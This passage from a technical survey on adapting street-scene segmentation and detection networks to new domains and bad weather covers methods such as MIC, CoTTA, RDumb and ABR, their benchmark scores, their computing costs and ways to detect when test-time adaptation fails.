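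This feedback harms rare classes most. Without rare class sampling, when the network began to recognise bicycles during training depended on the random order of the images. The later it began, the lower its final score for them, probably because it had already learned to label those pixels as a more common class. Two training runs with identical settings could therefore produce networks that differed considerably in how well they recognised bicycles. With rare class sampling, the network began to recognise bicycles earlier, and its final score varied less between runs.

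Hoyer and colleagues chose the size and number of MIC's hidden patches, and the weight of its new loss term, by comparing scores on labelled Cityscapes images from the target domain. A user without target labels can't do this, and bad settings can cancel MIC's benefit. DAFormer scored 68.3% without MIC and 70.6% with the best settings, but 66.2% with large hidden patches covering 30% of the image and 67.9% with the new loss term at ten times its normal weight.

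Good settings also don't always transfer between tasks. Changing the colours of the masked images helped slightly when adapting from game images to Cityscapes but lowered the score on ACDC from 59.8% to 58.7%, probably because it destroyed what little was visible at night. On an image classification task, updating the teacher much faster than usual raised accuracy from 80.5% to 92.8%. The researchers did keep most settings the same across the street-scene tasks. For DAFormer and HRDA, they reported the last version of each network, averaged over three runs, instead of picking the best. A manufacturer should still label a small set of target images, if only to check that adaptation has helped.

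### What a few cheap labels buy

If an engineer is already paying annotators, some of the labels can be used for training. *Weakly-Supervised Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation with Prototypical Contrastive Learning* (Das, Xian and colleagues, 2023) tests three cheap kinds of label: a list of the classes in an image, one labelled pixel per class, and coarse outlines without exact borders.

The method builds a prototype for each class, which is a typical feature vector computed from the target images. When a person has labelled individual pixels or drawn coarse outlines, it first averages the features of those labelled pixels. It then adds the pixels with pseudo-labels, giving more weight to those that resemble this average, so a few correct labels can reduce the influence of many wrong pseudo-labels. Training pulls each pixel's features towards the prototype of its class and away from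 the other prototypes. It also moves source features towards the target prototypes, but does not move target features towards the source, because the car will need the target features. When the researchers allowed movement in both directions, the score with coarse labels fell from 69.1% to 67.4%.

They used GTA as the source, Cityscapes as the target and DeepLabV2 as the network. The hours are for all 2,975 Cityscapes training images.

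| Labels on the real images | Time per image | Total hours | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ProDA, the best earlier method in the comparison) | – | 0 | 57.5 |
| List of classes | 30 seconds | 25 | 61.5 |
| One pixel per class | 45 seconds | 37 | 64.7 |
| Coarse outlines | 7 minutes | 347 | 69.1 |
| Full labels, without game images | 90 minutes | 4,463 | 67.4 |

A network trained on coarse outlines and game images beat one trained on full labels, at 8% of the labelling cost. The comparison somewhat favours the coarse outlines, because the fully supervised network had no game images. Cheap labels and synthetic images clearly complement each other, since a self-trained network given the cheapest labels, single labelled pixels, and no game images reached only 49.9%. For small budgets, single pixels gave the best return.

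With HRDA and MIC, DeepLabV2 has since reached 64.2% on the same task without any target labels, almost the same as Das and colleagues achieved with one labelled pixel per class. Das and colleagues also simulated their pixel labels by using a program to draw them at random from the full labels, whereas a person would probably click on the middle of an object and avoid difficult borders.

The study also did not include bad weather. Images taken in fog or at night are harder to annotate (ACDC took 3.3 hours per image), and annotators can't click on a distant pedestrian they can't see. In these conditions, quick labels, such as single clicks, seem most useful for correcting errors that self-training reinforces, as when a network misclassifies snow-covered pavement and then trains on its own wrong predictions.

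### Training without images from the target domain

Sometimes no target recordings exist. Normalization perturbation then exposes a network to artificial changes in style. A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of feature maps, called channels, each of which responds to a pattern such as an edge or a colour. The mean and spread of the values in the early channels depend strongly on the style of an image, including its contrast and brightness. Fan, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *Normalization Perturbation*, change both at random during training:

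$$y = \alpha\,(x - \mu) + \beta\,\mu$$

Here $x$ is a value in a channel, $\mu$ is the channel's mean for that image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random numbers centred on 1. Suppose the mean is 2 and a pixel has the value 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.5$, the mean rises to 3 and the pixel's value becomes 3.5, which is half as far from the mean as before. Fog has roughly the same effect on a picture. The shapes stay where they were, so the original labels remain valid. The method needs no extra network or training images.

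The researchers, who included Schiele and Dai, trained an object detector on Cityscapes with random changes of style and tested it on datasets it had not seen. Mean average precision rose from 22.0% to 44.0% on Foggy Cityscapes and from 21.8% to 30.1% on BDD100K, which comes from American roads, and did not fall on Cityscapes. In a comparison by Hoyer and colleagues, SADA, an adaptation method that trains on the foggy images, also scored 44.0%, and MIC raised that to 47.6%. The test set-ups may differ in details, but the random style changes came surprisingly close to the results of training on the foggy images.

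However, Foggy Cityscapes consists of Cityscapes images with computer-generated fog added, so the streets and the camera are the same as in training. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that performance in artificial fog is a poor predictor of performance in real fog. The smaller gain on BDD100K is the better guide to what a manufacturer could expect.

The experiments also suggest that the problem arises in the detector's early layers. When Fan and colleagues let those layers adjust to Cityscapes, the detector's score there rose from 58.1% to 59.5%, but its score in fog fell from 22.0% to 16.3%. The layers had apparently become too specialised for clear weather. Perturbing only a later layer, where features describe objects more than style, gave 27.7% in fog, far less than perturbing the early layers.

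*HGFormer* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2023) changes how the network labels an image. Most segmentation networks classify each pixel separately, so noise can change the labels of individual pixels. Others first group the pixels into one region per object or surface and classify each region, which averages out the noise. But *HGFormer* reports that these large regions become unreliable when the images differ from the training data.

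Their network therefore first divides the image into small regions, such as part of a car, and then groups these parts into whole regions. To find the parts, it lays a regular grid over the image and gives each cell an average feature vector. It compares each pixel with the nine nearest cells and assigns it to the most similar ones in proportion to their similarity, then recalculates the averages and repeats the process. The network classifies both the parts and the whole regions and adds the results. If it gets the outline of a whole bus wrong in the rain, it can still label the smaller parts correctly.

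Ding and colleagues trained on one domain and tested on others, using seven datasets. HGFormer generalised better than networks that classify single pixels and those that form whole regions directly. It can also complement normalization perturbation, because normalization perturbation changes the training data seen by the early layers, while HGFormer changes the final decision.

Target images are still worth collecting where possible. HRDA reached 57.4% on Cityscapes when trained only on game images with additional style changes, compared with 73.8% when also trained on unlabelled Cityscapes images.

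### Scores in 2026 and the role of large pretrained models

By March 2026, the best score on ACDC in the comparison by Wang and colleagues was 72.9%, from their own method, HeuSCM. Refign alone had already reached 72.1%. HeuSCM builds on HRDA and Refign and learns which classes to paste from clear images into bad-weather ones at each stage of training. It needs no target labels because its reward depends on how similar a class's features are in both domains and how distinct they are from those of other classes.

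Their comparison leaves out MIC, which scored 70.4% in 2022. Progress since then looks less impressive for safety when broken down by class. Sky rose from 87.0% to 96.4% and vegetation from 76.3% to 88.7%, together accounting for more than two-fifths of the gain in the average. Riders rose from 49.4% to 52.3%, but pedestrians fell from 71.3% to 70.9%, and cars, trucks, buses and bicycles also fell slightly. On DeepLabV2, MIC's older result with HRDA (60.4%) is still higher than HeuSCM's (58.7%).

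All the methods in that comparison build on DeepLabV2, DAFormer or HRDA. Engineers can now start from much larger vision models, such as DINOv2, which was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. The 72.9% is therefore a benchmark for adapting older networks, and is weak evidence of how well a large pretrained model would perform with or without adaptation.

Better pretraining may reduce the need for target images. When Hoyer and colleagues replaced DeepLabV2 with SegFormer, the score rose by 11.3 points without target images and by 4.0 with them, which narrowed the gap between the two from 19.9 to 12.6 points. However, HRDA later raised the score more with target images than without them.

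The department's contribution to this newer line of research is *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, a 2024 workshop paper that Keuper co-wrote. It compares large pretrained models under distribution shift and adds a normalization layer that uses text embeddings, numerical representations of words, to give the model information about the domain. In principle, an engineer could then prepare a model for a condition by describing it instead of filming it. To judge whether filming is still worthwhile, the engineer should train the same pretrained model with and without unlabelled bad-weather images and compare the scores for people and riders on real, labelled bad-weather images.

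## Adapting a model while it is running

A model can adapt on the road even if no images of the target conditions are available before deployment. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) describe how the group's method, CoTTA, does this.

### Why a model that teaches itself can get worse

TENT, an earlier method used as a baseline for CoTTA, adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. This helps when a prediction is right but reinforces the mistake when it is wrong, and the network keeps the change for the next image. Self-training before deployment has the same weakness, but there the labelled source images counteract it.

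Wang, Fink and colleagues showed the effect on CIFAR100-C, a set of small photographs of objects and animals with 15 kinds of artificial damage. They ran TENT on each kind in turn. On the first, it reduced the error rate from 73.0% to 37.2%. By the last, its error rate had risen to 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for the network without adaptation.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, describe each update of the weights as a sum:

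$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + d_n + \epsilon_n$$

Here $d_n$ is the step that correct labels would have produced, and $\epsilon_n$ is the error that wrong pseudo-labels add. These errors build up because each one changes the network that produces the next pseudo-labels.

Forgetting is a separate problem. Even with perfect labels, a network that trains only on foggy scenes for an hour can overwrite weights it needs in clear weather.

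### How CoTTA updates the network

CoTTA starts with two copies of the trained network, a student and a teacher. For each new image $x_t$, the teacher produces a pseudo-label:

$$y'_t = \begin{cases} f_{\theta'_t}(x_t) & \text{if } \operatorname{conf}\big(f_{\theta_0}(x_t)\big) \ge p_{th} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} f_{\theta'_t}\big(\mathrm{aug}_i(x_t)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

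The weights $\theta'_t$ belong to the teacher and $\theta_0$ to the original network. If the original network is confident about the image, CoTTA uses the teacher's prediction directly. If not, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions for $N$ altered copies, which removes some errors caused by accidental details of the image. For small photographs, the researchers used 32 copies with changes such as blur, noise and shifted colours. For street scenes, they used seven image sizes and mirror images. They limited averaging to low-confidence images because altered copies sometimes made predictions worse on easy ones. This check can fail in fog, where the original network may be confident but wrong.

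The student then learns to match the pseudo-label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y'_{tc}\,\log \hat{y}_{tc}$$

where $\hat{y}_{tc}$ is the student's score for class $c$. Unlike DAFormer, CoTTA keeps all the teacher's scores, not just the top class. A pixel that the teacher considers 60% road and 40% pavement therefore pulls the student less strongly towards "road".

The teacher then follows the student as in DAFormer, with $\alpha$ close to 1:

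$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Finally, CoTTA resets a few randomly chosen student weights to their original values:

$$W_{t+1} \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M)\odot W_{t+1}$$

Each entry of the mask $M$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Wang, Fink and colleagues set $p$ to 0.01, so a given weight has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of going 100 steps without being restored, and a 0.7% chance of going 500. If the student were updated on every image at ten images per second, almost every weight would return to its original value at least once a minute. This keeps the student close to the original network but limits what it can learn over a longer drive.

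The teacher supplies the output for the current image before the update, so an update helps only with later images.

### Results on damaged photographs and in real weather

The researchers first tested CoTTA on three sets of artificially damaged photographs, always at the greatest severity. The table gives error rates in percent. "New statistics" means the network uses the incoming images to recalculate the mean and spread in its normalization layers, without learning anything.

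| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 |
| New statistics | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 |
| TENT | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 |

CoTTA had the lowest error rate on all three, but on CIFAR10-C the new statistics alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement. On the same images, using the averaged teacher gave an error rate of 18.3%, adding averaging over altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and adding restoration reduced it to 16.2%. Restoration made little difference on the first few kinds of damage and helped more on later ones, as expected of a safeguard against gradual drift.

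To test adaptation in real weather, the researchers took a SegFormer network trained on Cityscapes and showed it 400 ACDC images each of fog, night, rain and snow, one image at a time. They repeated the sequence ten times. The table gives mIoU in percent, with arrows from the first round's score to the tenth's.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
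| New statistics | 62.3 | 38.0 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| TENT | 69.0 → 61.8 | 40.2 → 29.8 | 60.1 → 51.9 | 57.3 → 47.8 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 → 70.8 | 41.2 → 41.0 | 62.4 → 62.8 | 59.7 → 59.7 | 58.6 |

CoTTA stayed stable while TENT declined. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TENT and to the new statistics, because both were designed for a type of normalization layer that SegFormer uses only once. CoTTA's gain was also small, averaging 1.9 points overall and less than one point at night, when the network was least accurate. Adapting to the same images nine more times brought almost no further improvement.

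Adapting a model before deployment seems to work much better than adapting it while it is running. HRDA, which was trained in advance on unlabelled ACDC images, scored 68.0%, although it was tested on different images and at a higher resolution.

Later test-time methods have narrowed the gap a little. *TestDG* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) stores a compact summary of the previous condition and trains the network to produce features that do not reveal which condition an image comes from. Over three rounds of ACDC, it scored 62.3%, compared with 58.6% for CoTTA. On night images, it scored about 45%.

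Lee and colleagues also tested the networks on a weather condition they had left out of the adaptation. The unadapted network averaged 58.3%, CoTTA 58.5% and TestDG 59.0%. Adapting to some weather conditions, such as rain and snow, therefore does little to help with a new one, such as fog.

CoTTA's advantage also depends on the network. Lee and colleagues tested a vision transformer on CIFAR10-C and measured an error rate of 24.6% with CoTTA and 23.5% with TENT. In the original tests, CoTTA had the lower error rate.

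### The computing cost

An ordinary segmentation network processes each image once. CoTTA also runs the original network to check its confidence, trains the student, and may run the teacher on many altered copies of the image. If the teacher processes all seven image sizes, both normally and mirrored, it processes about 25 times as many pixels as a single pass. HRDA processed less than one image per second even without updates, so a car could hardly run CoTTA on such a network for every image.

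Sójka and colleagues timed CoTTA on 10,000 small photographs. It took 40.7 seconds, apparently using one altered copy of each photograph instead of 32, while the unadapted network took 3.4 seconds. They also found that this reduction in copies changed accuracy little on most of their tests. An engineer could therefore save much of the computing time by using one copy, although CoTTA would still be far slower than the unadapted network.

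### Depth, detection and tracking

Other papers applied the idea to tasks where a wrong update causes different errors. *Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), by Zhi Li, Shaoshuai Shi, Schiele and Dai, applied it to estimating depth from a single image. Such an image does not determine absolute distance, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. The network learns the usual scale from its training data. With a different camera or in different surroundings, it may order objects correctly by distance but place them all, say, 20% too far away, so that a pedestrian at 20 metres appears to be at 24.

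Their method aligns the features of the new images with those of the source domain, so that the learned scale applies again. It obtains pseudo-labels from a second branch of the network, which learns depth without labels, and discards those at pixels that fail a consistency check. Further terms in the training objective limit forgetting. The researchers reported that the method clearly improved on the unadapted model and outperformed earlier methods. Later work on the task includes *No Pose Estimation?* (2025), which adapts depth models without estimating the camera's position and orientation.

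Schiele also co-wrote *TeST* (Sinha, Gehler and colleagues, 2022), but as a researcher at Amazon Web Services in Tübingen, so it does not count as MPI-INF work. TeST adapts object detectors and segmentation networks with only 64 to 512 test images. It first trains a teacher network to produce similar features for mildly and strongly altered versions of an image, then freezes the teacher and trains a student network on the teacher's pseudo-labels. Sinha and colleagues reported results comparable to those of domain adaptation methods that used five to ten times as many target images. Unlike CoTTA, TeST adapts once to a collected batch, so its results are limited evidence of how it would perform over a long drive.

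*DARTH* (2023), by Mattia Segu, Schiele and Fisher Yu, is a collaboration between ETH Zurich and MPI-INF on tracking. A tracker has to find each object and recognise it again in the next frame, and a change of domain can disrupt both steps. DARTH adapts them together. In 2025, Schiele and Dai contributed to a journal paper, *Robust Object Detection with Domain-Invariant Training and Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. The method trains a detector to be less sensitive to style, as normalization perturbation also aims to do, and updates it after deployment. Combining the two makes sense because a detector that starts with fewer errors produces fewer wrong pseudo-labels.

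### Longer tests

Ten rounds of ACDC amount to 16,000 images, or 27 minutes of driving at ten images per second. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation on streams of 7.5 million images, which would last more than 200 hours at that rate. The streams are ordinary photographs with two kinds of artificial damage at a time, one slowly fading as the other grows stronger. The researchers kept the difficulty constant within each stream so that a fall in accuracy would indicate a problem with the adaptation.

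RDumb, the researchers' own method, adapts the network for 1,000 steps, resets it to its original weights, and starts again. The table gives accuracy in percent. The short test has 750,000 images.

| Method | Short test | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
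| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA nearly doubled the accuracy of the unadapted network on the short test but did worse than no adaptation on the long ones. Resetting works well because adaptation is fast. The underlying method reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 steps, so most of the 1,000 steps between resets were useful. But RDumb uses a different training objective from CoTTA, so the table does not show how much resets alone would have helped CoTTA.

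A complete reset briefly removes the benefit of adaptation, which would be dangerous in the middle of a foggy drive. A manufacturer could schedule resets for when the car is parked. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, instead reset the network when its predictions become unstable. Their method, ABR, compares the classes predicted by the current network with those predicted by an earlier version. If the amount of change, $LF_t$, rises quickly from its lowest value so far, $LF_{\min}$, ABR mixes the original weights back in:

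$$\theta_t = \lambda_t\,\theta_{\text{source}} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\theta_{t-1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{LF_t}{LF_t + LF_{\min}}$$

If the amount of change has tripled, the original weights make up three-quarters of the new ones. ABR scored 51.4%, 43.7% and 12.7% on the three long tests, better than RDumb on each.

Sójka and colleagues traced the problem to the teacher. After $n$ updates, the original weights directly contribute only a share $\beta^n$ of the teacher, where $\beta$ is the smoothing factor written as $\alpha$ above. With the usual value of 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. An averaged teacher therefore delays the build-up of errors but does not stop it. The researchers tried keeping the teacher fixed. The student can still improve because it is trained to match the teacher's predictions across differently altered versions of each image.

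The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of both versions of CoTTA on four standard tests, each repeated 20 times, and on one of Press and colleagues' long streams.

| Test | No adaptation | CoTTA | CoTTA, frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 56.5 | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 52.8 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 36.2 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| DomainNet-126 (several image styles) | 54.7 | 45.6 | 56.0 |
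| Long stream | 16.8 | 8.3 | 26.3 |

CoTTA beat every other method on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R but was worse than no adaptation on the other three tests. With the frozen teacher, much of the gain on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R was lost, but accuracy never fell below that of the unadapted network on any of the five tests. These results are for batches of 64 images, and a car that has to respond to each image cannot wait for a large batch. With batches of ten, CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped to 3.8%, while the version with the frozen teacher scored 27.6%.

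Random restoration should have prevented such failures, but its best setting varies. On repeated ImageNet-C, CoTTA scored 53.5% without restoration, 52.8% with a restoration probability of 0.001, and 24.8% with 0.01, the original paper's setting. On CIFAR10-C, it scored best with 0.1, at 73.1%. Press and colleagues used 0.001 in their main comparisons, as did Sójka and colleagues, so neither group tested CoTTA exactly as published.

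The most relevant long test for driving is a simulated street that gradually changes from day to night, again repeated 20 times. The unadapted segmentation network scored 58.4% mIoU. CoTTA scored 50.9% at its default learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and 61.5% at one-hundredth of that rate. With a frozen teacher, it scored 60.8% and 61.7% at the same two rates. Small updates may also explain why CoTTA was so stable on ACDC, where its developers used one-eighth of SegFormer's usual learning rate. Without labels for the road images, an engineer cannot directly tell which rate is small enough.

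### Noticing failure without labels

A manufacturer that lets cars update themselves needs to know when an update has gone wrong. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm that estimates a minimum error rate from the model's uncertainty. They define the uncertainty $u$ of a prediction as one minus the highest class score, and choose a threshold $\lambda$ that separates right from wrong predictions as well as possible on labelled source examples. For simple right-or-wrong errors, the average error rate so far, $\bar{R}_t$, then satisfies approximately

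$$\bar{R}_t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(u_k > \lambda_k) \;-\; P_0(u_0 > \lambda_0 \text{ and correct})$$

The first term is the share of uncertain predictions on the road, and the second is the share of predictions on source data that were uncertain but correct. Suppose the second share is 6% and a car is now uncertain about 30% of its predictions. Then at least 24% of all its predictions are probably wrong. If the error rate on source data was 10% and the manufacturer tolerates five points more, the alarm goes off. The actual method also allows for chance variation in both estimates, which limits the probability of a false alarm.

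Adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so the program recalculates the threshold after each update using 1,000 labelled source examples. A car would have to store these examples and process them repeatedly, even though test-time adaptation is meant for cases where the source data are unavailable.

In tests with four adaptation methods, including CoTTA, the alarm went off within 25 steps on severely damaged photographs and stayed silent on undamaged ones. It also worked when the researchers deliberately set the learning rate so high that the network ended up assigning every image to the same class.

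These were all image classification tasks, and several obstacles remain for driving. The formula works only if uncertainty still predicts errors reasonably well in the new conditions, which nobody can verify without labels. The statistical guarantee also assumes independent images, whereas neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Because the alarm uses an average over the whole drive, it can miss a short period with many errors. After nine hours with 10% errors and one hour of fog with 40%, the average is 13%, still below the 15% limit in the example above. An engineer could restart the count every few minutes, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

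Simpler checks can solve part of the problem. Running the adapted model on the stored source examples reveals forgetting, but not errors in fog. Comparing its predictions with the original network's shows how far the two have diverged, but not which is right. After an alarm, restoring the original weights helps only if adaptation caused the errors. If the fog is too dense, the original network will also fail, and the car has to slow down or stop.
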